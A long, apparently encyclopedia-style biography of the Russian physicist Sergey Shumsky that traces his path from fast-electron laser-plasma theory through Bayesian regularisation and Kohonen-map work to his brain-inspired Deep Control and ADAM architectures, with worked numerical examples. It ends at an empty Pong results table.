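# Sergey Shumsky: from plasma physics to brain-inspired artificial intelligence

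## Physics training and the move to neural networks

Sergey Aleksandrovich Shumsky is a Russian physicist who became an artificial-intelligence researcher. He began with the theory of laser-heated plasma and now designs AI systems modelled on how the brain controls behaviour. Readers outside Russia are most likely to come across his name at the yearly conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform the whole range of human tasks. The csauthors.net bibliography *Sergey Shumsky* lists papers there from 2022 and 2023. He has also written a popular book, *Vospitanie mashin* ("The Upbringing of Machines"), on the social and economic effects of machine intelligence. Lismio's audiobook listing describes it as a history of technological eras up to the present.

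Neural networks and reinforcement learning recur throughout Shumsky's career. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training uses data to adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Brain-inspired new agi architectures*, written at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), Shumsky (2022) connected both ideas to biology. According to the paper, evolution gradually gave the brain a hierarchy of reinforcement learners, and a working model called ADAM copies this design.

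About the education behind all this there is little on record. The profile at Math-Net.Ru's *Shumsky, Sergei Aleksandrovich*, a page of the Russian mathematics portal, gives a degree of Candidate of physico-mathematical sciences, roughly a PhD, in 1988. It names no university and no thesis. The two papers that came out just before the degree, both with the physicist V. B. Rozanov, deal with laser plasma, so that is the likely subject of the dissertation, but this is an inference. (The surname is common enough to cause mix-ups: Math-Net.Ru's *Shumsky Aleksei Evgen'evich* describes a different scientist, a professor who works on fault diagnosis.)

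### Fast electrons in a laser plasma

In laser fusion, powerful beams heat the surface of a small capsule of hydrogen fuel. The surface boils off, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward. If this works, the fuel becomes dense and hot enough for nuclei to fuse. The beams soon hit plasma (free electrons and ions) instead of solid matter. This plasma, called the corona, streams off the capsule and is denser closer to it.

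Light can enter such a cloud only up to a certain depth. When something pushes the electrons of a plasma aside, they swing back at a natural frequency that rises with the square root of the density. Physicists call the density critical where this frequency equals that of the laser. For light of wavelength λ, in micrometres, it is about

n = 1.1 × 10²¹ / λ² electrons per cubic centimetre,

or roughly 10²¹ for a neodymium laser, whose wavelength is 1.06 micrometres. Most of the light turns back at or before this surface. But if the beam arrives at a slant, with its electric field pointing partly along the slope of the density, the field drives the electrons at exactly the frequency at which they swing by themselves. The oscillation builds up as a playground swing does under well-timed pushes. In a thin layer the field can grow much stronger than that of the laser beam, and its pressure pushes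 plasma out of the layer. The result is a caviton, a hollow in the density with a strong field inside.

An electron that wanders through the hollow feels a force that reverses every half-period. A textbook estimate, for a layer of width d with a uniform field E, gives the change in the electron's speed v as

Δv = (2eE/mω) · sin(ωd/2v) · cos φ.

Here e and m are the electron's charge and mass, ω is the laser frequency (in radians per second), and φ depends on the moment of crossing. The change is largest when the crossing takes half a period, because the force then points in one direction throughout. When the crossing takes a whole number of periods, the pushes cancel. Some electrons therefore leave the layer with far more energy than the plasma around them.

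Rozanov and Shumsky (1986), in *Dependences of characteristics of fast electrons on laser radiation parameters*, used a simple model of a caviton to calculate the number of fast electrons and their temperature, meaning their typical energy. Both quantities depend on the laser's energy flux and on the plasma temperature near the critical density. Because an experimenter does not set that plasma temperature directly, Rozanov and Shumsky then used a model of a steady corona, in which fresh plasma replaces what streams away, to relate the fast electrons to the properties of the incoming beam.

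Electrons usually cross the resonance field more than once, because those that fly outwards leave positive charge behind, which pulls many of them back. If the phase φ is random each time, the kicks add up like the steps of a random walk, and nine crossings spread the speeds about three times as widely as one. In *Formation of a fast-electron spectrum accompanying multiple interaction with plasma resonance fields*, Rozanov and Shumsky (1987) worked out the resulting energy distribution, including the case of electrons that bounce repeatedly off the edge of the expanding plasma. They also discussed how a multimode laser, whose beam mixes several frequencies or spatial patterns, suppresses the fast electrons.

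Fast electrons travel ahead of the compression and heat the fuel too early, which makes it harder to compress. Designers of fusion targets want to know how much preheating a given laser intensity will cause and how to reduce it.

Several Soviet groups worked on the problem. Lazarev and Shirokovskaya (1984), in *Spectrum of fast electrons under anomalous absorption conditions*, had already calculated how the temperature of the fast electrons depends on laser intensity, angle of incidence and plasma temperature, partly by numerically solving the equations of motion for the whole electron population. Fast electrons could also come from mechanisms other than the caviton. *Generation of fast electrons in a laser plasma* (1986) attributed a large number of them, above about 10¹⁵ watts per square centimetre, to short waves that an instability excites in the plasma. The papers by Rozanov and Shumsky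 are best read as simplified models of one mechanism among several. Math-Net.Ru counts eleven citations of their 1986 paper and six of its successor. Demchenko (2021), in *Numerical simulation of laser radiation absorption taking into account the resonant mechanism*, was still modelling resonance absorption and fast electrons for fusion targets at the Lebedev Physical Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences (FIAN) in Moscow.

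### Letting the data set the penalty

Math-Net.Ru lists nothing by Shumsky between 1987 and 2003, and the papers after the gap are about learning from data. Shumsky changed fields during this gap, which also includes part of the textbook and company work. The change was complete by 2002, when Shumsky lectured on "Bayesian regularisation of learning" at a Moscow school on neuroinformatics. *Bayesian regularization in the problem of point-by-point function approximation using orthogonalized basis* (Nuzhny, 2011) cites the lecture.

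Regularisation is a cure for a common failure of neural networks. Suppose a network has to learn an unknown curve from a few noisy measurements. One simple kind of network adds up N fixed functions ψ, each multiplied by an adjustable weight a:

h(x) = a₁ψ₁(x) + a₂ψ₂(x) + … + a_Nψ_N(x).

With as many functions as measurements, the network can usually pass through every point exactly. It has then learned the noise along with the curve, and between the points it may swing far from the truth. Nuzhny and Shumsky (2003), in *The Bayes regularization in the problem of function of many variables approximation*, written at FIAN, treated this as an ill-posed problem, one in which the data leave too many answers open. The remedy is to narrow the choice of answers. Nuzhny and Kuchugov (2010), in *Bayesian Regularization of Function Approximation Using Orthogonalized Bases*, restate the method. Training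 minimises

F = Σ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² + λ Σ aₙ²,

where the yᵢ are the measured values. The first sum is the misfit. The second is a penalty on large weights, which wild curves usually need, and λ fixes how much misfit the network should accept for the sake of smaller weights.

Everything now hangs on λ. A common way to choose it is to hold back part of the data, try several values and keep the one that predicts the held-back part best. Nuzhny and Kuchugov object that the answer depends on how one happens to split the data, and that trying many splits is expensive. The Bayesian method uses all the data at once. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve whose narrowness is β, and that the weights, before anyone has seen the data, follow a bell curve whose narrowness is α. The most probable weights are then those that minimise

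β Σ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² + α Σ aₙ²,

which is the same problem as before with λ = α/β.

The remaining step is to estimate α and β from the data. The evidence for a pair of values is the probability of the actual measurements, averaged over all the weights that the pair allows. It is highest at an intermediate α. If α is very large, the network can produce only nearly flat curves, so measurements with a clear shape are improbable. If α is very small, almost any curve is possible, and the probability is spread over so many possible measurements that little of it falls on the actual ones. The 2003 method starts from a guess for α and β, solves a set of linear equations for the weights, holds the weights fixed while it improves α and β, and repeats until the weights settle.

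Nuzhny and Kuchugov later found a case that needs no repetition. If the functions are orthonormal (at the measured points, the products of any two of them sum to zero and the squares of each sum to one), then

λ = (Y − S) / (S·L/N − Y),

with L the number of measurements, Y the sum of their squares, and S the part of Y that the N functions capture. Each weight is its unpenalised value divided by 1 + λ.

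An example uses four measurements, 4, 2, 2 and 0, and two functions. One function equals ½ at all four points, and the other equals ½ at the first two and −½ at the last two. Without a penalty, the weights are 4 and 2, and the network's output is a step function with height 3 over the first pair of points and 1 over the second. Here Y = 24 and S = 4² + 2² = 20, so λ = 4/16 = 0.25. The weights shrink to 3.2 and 1.6, and the steps to 2.4 and 0.8. If the scatter doubles around the same averages, the measurements become 5, 1, 3 and −1. S is still 20 but Y is 36, so λ = 16/4 = 4 and the steps shrink to 0.6 and 0.2. The greater scatter raises the penalty sixteenfold, without anyone supplying a noise level.

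With three times the original scatter (6, 0, 4, −2), the formula fails, giving λ = −2.25. It fails even though the example has more measurements than functions (four against two), which Nuzhny and Kuchugov state is enough to keep α and β positive. S/N must also exceed Y/L, meaning that the functions must capture more per function than the data hold per point. Otherwise, the evidence keeps rising as the penalty grows, and the best-supported curve is a flat line at zero. That curve is reasonable for data that look like noise, but the closed formula cannot produce it.

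Nuzhny and Kuchugov date the popularity of the evidence principle to the end of the 1980s and cite David MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) for the framework. In 2003, Nuzhny and Shumsky contributed a worked-out procedure for networks of this simple type. The simple algebra depends on the weights entering the sum directly, and it does not carry over to networks with many layers. The method has remained in use within these limits. In *Estimation of uncertainty in the regression problem with Bayesian regularization* (2025), Nuzhny and Saveleva use the same kind of penalised sum and examine how uncertain its predictions are.

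### A catalogue of turbulent flows

Shumsky also took neural networks back to laser fusion, and to Rozanov. The obstacle this time was the Rayleigh–Taylor instability. When a heavy fluid rests on a light one, any ripple on the boundary grows, and the heavy fluid sinks in fingers while the light one rises in bubbles. In a fusion capsule the heavy shell presses on the light fuel, and the acceleration plays the part of gravity. A small ripple grows in time t as

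exp(t·√(Agk)), with A = (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/(ρ₁ + ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the heavy and light densities, g is the acceleration, and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. A ripple a quarter as long has twice the growth rate. The formula soon stops applying, since the fingers break up into turbulence and shell material mixes with the fuel.

Physicists had two ways to calculate that later stage, and Nuzhny, Rozanov and colleagues (2004) found problems with both in *Prediction of RT-instability-induced turbulent mixing in the laser fusion problem*. Direct simulation takes a great deal of computing and requires exact initial conditions. Semi-empirical models need less computing, but researchers must determine many constants. The FIAN team, which included Shumsky and R. V. Stepanov, proposed learning from completed simulations instead.

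Nuzhny, Rozanov and colleagues described the method in a conference talk the year before, *Investigation of RTI-induced turbulent mixing in the ICF problem* (2003). They started from many two-dimensional simulations by a code named NUT, each a series of snapshots of physical quantities across the flow. A snapshot holds too many numbers to compare directly, so they first applied a wavelet transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of patches of different sizes and positions. (The staircase functions in the example above are closely related to the simplest wavelets.) They then fed the list of coefficients into a Kohonen map, a neural network with a single layer of units on a grid. Each unit holds a list of numbers as long as the input. For every input, the program finds the unit with the nearest list and shifts that list, and those of its neighbours on the grid, a little towards the input.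 With a step of one half, for example, a value of 2 facing an input of 4 moves to 3. After many rounds, similar flows land close together on the grid without anyone having labelled them.

The system then predicts how a new flow will develop by using its initial state to pick out the known flow it should come to resemble. The journal version, *Development of semi-parametric models of Raleigh–Taylor instability by means of neuronet processing* (Nuzhny, Rozanov and colleagues, 2004), reports a stable description of the mixing and "a possibility in principle" of predicting how turbulent flows develop. This caution is justified, because the forecasts can be no better than the collection of known flows they draw on, and turbulence behaves differently in two dimensions than in three.

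The collection grew after Shumsky was no longer listed as an author on the papers. Zmitrenko, Rozanov and colleagues (2005), in *Прямое численное моделирование и нейрокомпьютерный вейвлет-анализ турбулентного перемешивания* ("Direct numerical simulation and neurocomputer wavelet analysis of turbulent mixing"), described a database of more than 250 simulations, which also covered a related instability triggered by shock waves. Physicists still use neural networks to study the problem. *Learning Turbulence Closures with Physics-Informed Neural Networks for the Rayleigh-Taylor Transition* (2026) uses networks whose training penalises violations of the physical equations, a constraint that a Kohonen map lacks.

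Shumsky kept a FIAN affiliation until at least 2018. In April of that year he spoke about AI at the plasma physicists' annual conference in Zvenigorod, where the FIAN team had presented its turbulence work. In *Состояние и перспективы исследований по искусственному интеллекту* ("The state and prospects of research on artificial intelligence"), Shumsky (2018) said that the old hope of programming intelligence by writing down the laws of thought had been unrealistic, and that engineers need to program only the ability to learn. The FIAN team had made a similar argument about turbulence, where hand-built models had also proved inadequate. Shumsky said that existing AI systems imitate separate parts of the brain, such as those for sensation or motivation. To build a general AI, he said, researchers would need to understand how the parts work together, and the practical benefit would be a new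 kind of operating system, an "artificial psyche" for robots.

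## Teaching, books and applied work

Shumsky also taught neural networks to people from other fields. With A. A. Ezhov he wrote a textbook, *Нейрокомпьютинг и его применения в экономике и бизнесе* ("Neurocomputing and its applications in economics and business"). In the 1990s, "neurocomputing" was the usual Russian word for computing with neural networks. The Russian online university INTUIT opened a course with the same title as the book in December 2006, but the course page lists no authors, so only the title connects the two. According to the page, the course is for programmers and economists, takes about fifteen and a half hours, and has about 1,960 students.

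The reading list has more than a hundred items, and a good part of it is about money. Several works treat the market as a forecasting problem. The usual method is to give a network the last few prices and train it to predict the next one. With a window of three days and prices of 10, 12, 11, 13 and 14, the first training example pairs (10, 12, 11) with 13, and the second pairs (12, 11, 13) with 14. The network's builder has to choose the length of the window, and the network receives no information from before it.

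Other items are about credit, including a 1968 paper on predicting bankruptcy from a company's financial ratios and several attempts to reproduce bond ratings with neural networks. Two more describe ways of turning a trained network into readable rules. A bank may need such rules to explain why it refused a loan, because the network's weights don't provide a reason.

The list also includes a "Self-Organizing Atlas of Russian Banks", published in 1998. A balance sheet has too many lines to plot on a page, so a first layer of units combines lines that tend to rise and fall together. A Kohonen map, the kind of network that the FIAN team later used to sort turbulent flows, then places similar banks side by side on a grid. Each page of the atlas colours this grid by a different quantity.

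Another group of items concerns the Hopfield network, a memory that can restore a damaged pattern. Its units take the values +1 or −1, and every pair has a connection w. The network has an energy

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where s stands for the value of a unit and the sum counts each pair once. A unit changes its value only if that lowers the energy. To store the pattern (+1, −1, +1), one sets each connection to the product of the two values it joins, which gives −1 between the first and second units, +1 between the first and third, and −1 between the second and third. The damaged copy (+1, +1, +1) has an energy of 1. Flipping the second unit lowers it to −3 and restores the pattern. But the mirror image (−1, +1, −1) also has an energy of −3, so the network will "remember" it too, although nobody stored it. The reading list has a paper on removing such false memories and another on occasions when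 they are useful.

### The semantic processor

By 2012 Shumsky was applying these ideas to text and was also involved with a company, IQMen. Zonebourse's *Sergey Aleksandrovich Shumskiy*, a page on a site for investors, lists him and Ulvi Kasimov as the founders of IQMen, established in Moscow on 7 May 2008, and describes its products as systems for managing business processes and for searching and analysing large volumes of information. The site is a weak source, since it elsewhere dates the company to 2009 and calls Shumsky a former president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, a post he never held. An abstract for the plasma physicists' conference in Zvenigorod in February 2012 is better evidence of his connection to IQMen, because in it Shumsky gave FIAN as his institute and an IQMen e-mail address.

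In his abstract *Мозг и Язык: индексация смыслов* ("Brain and Language: indexing meanings"), Shumsky (2012) proposed a search engine that would index the meaning of texts. He wrote that nearly all human knowledge was now in digital form and open to the public, but that there was so much of it that specialists struggled to find what they needed. An index of meanings would group врач and доктор together, since both mean "doctor". An ordinary index lists the documents that contain each word, so a search for врач misses a page that has only доктор.

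The design came from a theory of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Shumsky cited *On Intelligence* (2005) by Jeff Hawkins and Sandra Blakeslee, and a Stanford thesis by Dileep George that worked out a related model. In this theory, the cortex processes signals in much the same way everywhere, whether they come from the eyes or the ears. Shumsky wanted a "language organ" that worked similarly, in which one kind of module would find the structure of words and, at a higher level, the structure of sentences.

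The module is a variant of the recursive self-organising map, which Thomas Voegtlin described in 2002. An ordinary Kohonen map has no memory, and it responds to the letter *a* in the same way wherever the letter stands. In Voegtlin's version each unit holds two lists of numbers. One list, w, describes an input. The other, c, describes the state of the whole map a moment earlier. The unit's misfit is

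d = α·|x(t) − w|² + β·|y(t−1) − c|²,

where x(t) is the present input, y(t−1) is the previous pattern of responses across the map, and α and β set the importance of each. A unit responds with strength exp(−d), so a perfect match gives 1. Training works as in an ordinary Kohonen map, except that both lists shift.

Suppose that three units represent "*a* after *c*", "*a* after *h*" and "*e* after *c*", and that α is 1 and β is 0.5. The map has reached the *a* in *cat*. The first unit matches the letter exactly and has a context misfit of, say, 0.1, so its total is 0.05 and its response is 0.95. The second also matches the letter but has a context misfit of 0.9, so its total is 0.45 and its response is 0.64. The third has the right context but the wrong letter. If its letter misfit is 1, its total is 1.05 and its response is 0.35.

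These three responses become the context for the next letter. In *hat* the same units would respond with 0.64, 0.95 and 0.23. When *t* arrives, the map is in a different state in the two words, even though the preceding letter was the same, so different units can win. This method doesn't require choosing a window, as the share prices did, but the trace of each letter fades as new ones come in. A larger β makes it last longer.

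A single map of this kind can pick out frequent strings of letters. In Russian, where endings carry much of the grammar, many of these strings will be parts of words. The ending *-ами*, for example, follows many stems, as in *книгами* ("books") and *картами* ("maps"), and often means "with" or "by means of" several things. If the first map passes its responses to a second, the second can work with these strings instead of single letters. It can then learn a piece of syntax, such as that the word *с* ("with") often comes before a noun in *-ами*. This example is only illustrative, since the abstract does not give the number of maps in the chain or explain how it marked the end of a word. According to Shumsky, such a chain can learn to analyse words, phrases and sentences.

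### Meaning from neighbours

None of this is enough for the machine to match *врач* with *доктор*, which means the same thing. To do that, Shumsky relied on an old idea in linguistics, that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. The prototype learned meanings without a dictionary, from statistics about which words people use together.

Counting neighbours is the simplest way to see how this works. Suppose that a small collection of texts gives these counts for four words:

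| Word | near "drink" | near "hot" | near "late" | near "station" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| coffee | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| train | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A common way to measure similarity is to multiply two rows column by column, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For *tea* and *coffee*, the products add up to 48 + 12 + 2 + 0 = 62 and the lengths are 9 and 7, so the similarity is 62/63, or 0.98. *Bus* and *train* also score 0.98, while *tea* and *bus* score only 8/81, or 0.10. *Tea* and *coffee* can score high even if they never occur in the same sentence. A Kohonen map trained on such rows would put the two drinks in one region and the two vehicles in another, and the search engine could file documents by region.

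The example also shows a weakness, because *tea* and *coffee* are not synonyms, and someone looking for the history of the tea trade does not want pages about coffee. Opposites cause the same problem, because *hot* and *cold* both occur near *water* and *weather*. A word with two meanings also has only one row of counts. The row for Russian *ключ*, which means both a key and a spring of water, would mix words about locks with words about streams. The recursive maps might separate the two meanings, since they respond to a word differently depending on what came before it, but the abstract includes no test of this.

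Shumsky called the prototype a highly parallel "semantic processor" and announced results from training it on a large body of Russian texts. The abstract gives neither the size of that collection nor any measure of how well the processor found documents. Without a comparison against ordinary keyword search on the same questions, the processor's value to users is unknown.

Language models have since taken over the task. They too learn from context without labels. But their training adjusts all the layers together to predict a missing or next word, while each map in a chain like Shumsky's adapts only to its own input. Most of them can also use earlier words directly instead of relying on a fading trace, and they represent *ключ* differently in a sentence about doors than in one about streams.

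Shumsky later applied the same principle to behaviour instead of words. In *MARTI-4*, Pivovarov and Shumsky (2022) group the states of a game-playing program by what tends to come before and after them.

### From the textbook to the brain

In January 2015 Shumsky lectured at the school attached to the Neuroinformatics conference in Moscow, again as a FIAN physicist. His printed lecture, *Реинжиниринг архитектуры мозга* ("Reverse-engineering the architecture of the brain"), is the first in the volume. Shumsky (2015) told the students that research on cells and genes could go on for decades, and that engineers would do better to start with an overview of the brain and ask what each large part is for. He compared this overview to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle box, which makes the pieces easier to place.

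The recursive maps of the semantic processor now served as a model of the neocortex, which makes up about 95 per cent of the human cortex. Shumsky described it as roughly 100,000 local maps. Each map recognises a single feature and assigns it one of a few dozen values, such as the letters of an alphabet or the 32 points of the compass. Each unit of a map is a column of tissue 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres across, with about 10,000 neurons. Neighbouring columns inhibit one another, so only one in each map stays active.

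Shumsky admitted that this was a drastic simplification, but the figures are roughly consistent. He put the area of the cortex at about 2,000 square centimetres, which leaves two square millimetres for each map. That is enough for 28 of the smallest columns or ten of the largest, a little short of "a few dozen".

The lecture also explained how such a map could learn without a teacher. If x is the activity of an incoming fibre and y that of the neuron it reaches, the connection between them changes in proportion to

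xy − ⟨xy⟩,

where the brackets mean the average over time. If the product is usually 0.2 and is now 0.9, the connection grows in proportion to 0.7. If it is 0.2 again, nothing happens. The cortex therefore learns only from events that it did not expect.

Shumsky drew on a then-new theory to account for the memory of earlier inputs. The lower layers of the cortex send their signals to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and get them back about a tenth of a second later, together with fresh input. The code at any moment therefore contains a compressed history from which one could reconstruct earlier inputs, with more error the further back they are. In vision, such a code implicitly holds the speeds of objects as well as their positions. Shumsky reported that a fairly realistic simulation of the visual cortex recognised objects in complicated moving scenes much better with this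 feedback. He suggested that the arrangement may explain why the neocortex grew so much in mammals.

In the lecture, Shumsky also used a sparse Hopfield network, with few connections per neuron, to describe the hippocampus, an older part of the cortex that stores particular episodes. The neocortex recognises only patterns it has encountered many times, but the hippocampus can store any pattern at once. Shumsky put its limit at some tens of thousands of patterns. During sleep, the hippocampus replays what it has stored repeatedly, which gradually trains the neocortex.

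According to Shumsky, a cortex alone could not think, because associations would spread through it like waves on water, with nothing to hold them to a plan. The semantic processor had the same limitation, since it could sort its input but had no basis for preferring one thing to another. Most of the rest of the lecture covers the parts of the brain that make the choice, in an architecture Shumsky was already calling Deep Control.

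He continued to speak about AI to scientists outside the field, and Math-Net.Ru lists his talk of 23 April 2018 on open questions in AI. In 2019 RIOR published his book *Machine Intelligence*, two years before his popular book on the upbringing of machines.

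## Deep Control and ADAM: how the proposed artificial mind works

Shumsky designed Deep Control so that a machine could learn plans within plans. Someone cooking for guests, for example, chooses a menu and decides what to buy, but leaves the details of chopping the onions until it is time to chop them.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, works differently. Its neural network judges positions and suggests good moves, but only for the next turn. To look further ahead, the program has to search a large tree of possible continuations, one move at a time. Shumsky (2019), in his talk *The Symbolic Mind of Robots*, put the computing spent on this search at 500 teraflops-years, against 3 for adjusting the network's weights. (A teraflops-year is a year's work at a trillion operations a second.)

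The search takes a lot of computation because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With c choices at each of L steps, there are c^L courses of action, so three choices over twenty steps give about 3.5 billion. If the twenty steps are divided into four stages of five, with three options for each stage, there are only 3⁴ = 81 outlines, and each stage has 3⁵ = 243 detailed versions. Working out the stages one by one takes about a thousand comparisons in all. But the planner needs a good set of stages to choose from.

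In older cognitive architectures, which are programs that imitate the overall organisation of the mind, people supplied the stages by writing rules. Shumsky (2022), in *ADAM: a model of artificial psyche*, quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 statement that every existing method of hierarchical planning relied on a hierarchy made by humans. This was slightly overstated, as Shumsky and Baskov (2023), in *ADAM: A Prototype of Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic AGI*, cite several earlier attempts to learn such hierarchies. They note, however, that nearly all of these stop at two levels, because layers that learn at the same time tend to disrupt each other. *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer* (2025) still describes earlier hybrids of planning and learning as using handcrafted or discretised symbols.

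AI agents have improved greatly since Shumsky set out the problem between 2019 and 2022. The evaluation organisation METR rates a task by how long a human expert needs for it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at software tasks of roughly 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. By then the best models could finish tasks of about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, but they remained weaker than people at work that called for judgment. These agents are language models without a stack of layers like Shumsky's, and they can write a plan in ordinary words and revise it as they go.

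### One signal through a layer

Every layer of Deep Control does the same job with the same modules. At each moment, ADAM, the program Shumsky wrote to try out the design at MIPT, receives a single list of numbers containing the sensor readings, the motor settings and a reward. It predicts the next list and sends the predicted motor settings straight to the motors. When its sensor predictions are wrong, the program can learn from the error, even if no reward arrives.

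The Coder first turns the list into symbols. Each of its several parts has grouped similar past lists into its own set of clusters, and gives a new list the symbol of the nearest cluster. Seven parts with 30 clusters each can produce 30⁷, or about 22 billion, different codes. Shumsky compared this with the roughly ten billion "cognitive acts" in a human life, which corresponds to four a second for eighty years. The usable number of codes may be far smaller, because two parts that divide the lists in the same way produce only 30 codes together instead of 900.

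The symbols go to the Parser, which looks for chains that keep coming back. Suppose that a robot is learning to use doors, and that A means standing at a door, B gripping the handle, C an open door and D a door that won't move. Its record reads

A B C A B D A B C A B C.

The most common pair is AB, which occurs four times. If the Parser stores it as a single unit M, the record shortens to M C M D M C M C. The most common pair is now MC, and storing it as N shortens the record to N M D N N, which has five units instead of the original twelve. Shumsky calls these units morphemes, after the smallest meaningful parts of words. The procedure is byte pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress files. Many language models now use it to divide text into pieces.

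ADAM counts pairs of symbols as they arrive and creates a morpheme when a pair's count passes a threshold. Each part of the Coder has its own alphabet, so Shumsky and Baskov combine the parts' evidence by summing ln(1 + C) over all of them, where C is a part's count for the pair. The logarithm favours pairs that several parts have counted. A pair that two parts have each counted three times scores 2 ln 4 = 2.77, while a pair that a single part has counted nine times scores ln 10 = 2.30.

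Semantic memory stores how often each morpheme follows every other, and these counts are the program's model of the world. In the shortened record M C M D M C M C, the robot has gripped a handle four times and the door has opened three times, so the estimated probability that the door opens after a grip is 0.75.

A separate value function stores how much reward tends to follow each morpheme. After morpheme w gives way to w′, the program changes the value of w by the SARSA rule, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

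V(w) ← V(w) + α(r + γV(w′) − V(w)).

Here r is the reward, α the learning rate, and γ a discount on later rewards. Suppose V(w) = 2, V(w′) = 5, r = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The reward and V(w′) together imply a value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 above the old estimate, so V(w) rises by a tenth of the difference, to 2.35. If a morpheme with value 0 came before w and brought no reward, its value would then rise to about 0.21. In this way, credit for a reward gradually spreads back to the actions that led to it.

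The Planner combines the two memories. In the 2023 version, it multiplies the value of each possible next morpheme by the probability that it will follow the current one, and chooses the morpheme with the highest product. A morpheme worth 10 with a probability of 0.2 scores 2 and loses to one worth 4 with a probability of 0.8, which scores 3.2. This keeps the program from pursuing unlikely successes. It may also make the program repeat old habits, because the probabilities come from its own past behaviour and a good move that it has seldom tried will score badly. ADAM begins with a period of exploration, but neither paper describes how it explores after that.

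Last comes the Decoder. In the bottom layer it translates the chosen morpheme, step by step, back into numbers for the motors.

Shumsky matched most of the modules to parts of the brain:

| Part of ADAM | What it does | Brain counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | turns numbers into symbols | hypercolumns of the neocortex, in each of which one column wins |
| Parser | finds recurring chains | recursive modules of the neocortex |
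| Semantic memory | counts what follows what | probably the same recursive modules |
| Value function | estimates future reward | basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain |
| Reward signal | drives changes in value | dopamine system of the midbrain |

The evidence for these matches varies. Neuroscientists have studied hypercolumns directly, but Shumsky calls the recursive modules hypothetical. He does not give the Planner and Decoder separate counterparts in the brain, though he says the basal ganglia control what the cortex does next.

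### Morphemes go up, plans come down

A single layer can't look far ahead. Shumsky and Baskov cite a mathematical result that the number of learning steps in Q-learning, a related method, grows with the cube of the planning horizon, so looking ten times as far ahead takes about a thousand times as many steps. They therefore limit each layer to a horizon of about ten units and leave longer-range planning to the layers above.

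When a lower layer has finished with a morpheme, it sends up a description of which morphemes the program tends to use before and after it. The semantic processor used the same idea to derive word meanings. The next layer's Coder sorts these descriptions into clusters, as the bottom Coder did with sensor readings. If a robot sometimes pushes a door with its hand and sometimes with its shoulder, and both usually come between reaching a door and entering a room, the two actions should get similar codes. The upper layer can then treat them as one step, "go through the door".

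Plans travel the other way. The upper Decoder turns its chosen step into a ranked list of morphemes that could carry it out, and the lower Planner picks from the list based on the current situation. If the robot were holding a box, for example, it would use its shoulder instead of its hands. Whenever a new symbol arrives, the Planner discards plans that no longer fit. If the Decoder has no stored list for a situation, the Coder's parts vote.

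ADAM starts with one layer and adds another when the top layer has collected enough material to form clusters. Shumsky and Baskov conclude that the horizon grows exponentially with the number of layers and is "potentially unlimited". The growth rate depends on the length of the morphemes. If a basic step lasts a quarter of a second, seven layers cover about a month when each morpheme contains ten units from the layer below, but only nine minutes when each contains three.

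Another difficulty is that a lower layer keeps adding morphemes after the layer above has formed its clusters, so the descriptions it passes up keep changing. This resembles the instability that Shumsky and Baskov report in other hierarchical systems. Building the layers one after another may reduce the instability, but measuring by how much would require a run with several layers.

### ADAM on two control problems

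The results in the 2022 paper come from a one-layer version of ADAM, which Shumsky tested on two exercises from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. In CartPole, the program moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. It earns one point for every step, with a target of 200 steps. In MountainCar, the program rocks an underpowered car back and forth in a valley until it can climb to a flag. The program loses one point for every step and has to reach the flag in fewer than 200.

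ADAM's rewards rose in both exercises over several thousand attempts. This is reasonable evidence that the modules work together and that the program can learn from delayed reward, which MountainCar requires. Shumsky gives no scores for other methods on the same exercises, so the plots don't show whether ADAM learned quickly or slowly. The runs also had no second layer, so they didn't test plans within plans. Shumsky nevertheless states in the paper's abstract that ADAM learns longer and more complex behaviour as the number of levels increases.

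### MARTI-4 plays Pong

Pivovarov and Shumsky used two layers in MARTI-4, a separate program whose paper the AGI Society lists for its 2022 conference. MARTI-4 learned Pong, the Atari game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. It received the contents of the game computer's memory instead of the picture on the screen. They chose this input as a rough imitation of the brain's behavioural centres, which they say work with information that other areas have already processed. They add that neural networks usually learn better from the picture.

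The program divides the memory contents at random among many small modules, so each receives only a part. One may receive the ball's horizontal position and another its height. Pivovarov and Shumsky first had the program follow whichever module predicted the highest reward. This failed because at any moment some module predicted a high reward for a wrong move. They replaced this rule with a vote. For each possible move, the program counts the modules that predict any positive reward, then chooses the move with the highest count. A module that predicts a very large reward therefore has no more influence than one that predicts a small reward.

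Pong gives few rewards, since a point may take hundreds of steps. MARTI-4 therefore adds a reward for pleasant surprises. A module signals a surprise when the new situation is estimated to bring much more reward than the one it predicted. When enough modules do so, all of them receive an extra reward of 1, the same as for winning a point. The bracket in the SARSA rule already measures something similar, because it is positive when events turn out better than the old estimate.

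Pivovarov and Shumsky stopped most games after 500 steps. At first MARTI-4 typically lost 0:15. After 500 to 700 games, which took three to four hours on one ordinary processor, typical scores were 2:2 or 1:0, and the average deficit had shrunk from 15 points to about 1. Scores were low because rallies lasted longer, so the program had clearly learned to return the ball. The games were too short to show whether it could win.

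For comparison with earlier work, they also ran full games, which end at 21 points or after five minutes of play. The program trained for 500 games and then played 500 more for its score, and Pivovarov and Shumsky averaged three such trials. The score is the program's points minus its opponent's:

| Player | Average score in Pong |
|---|---|
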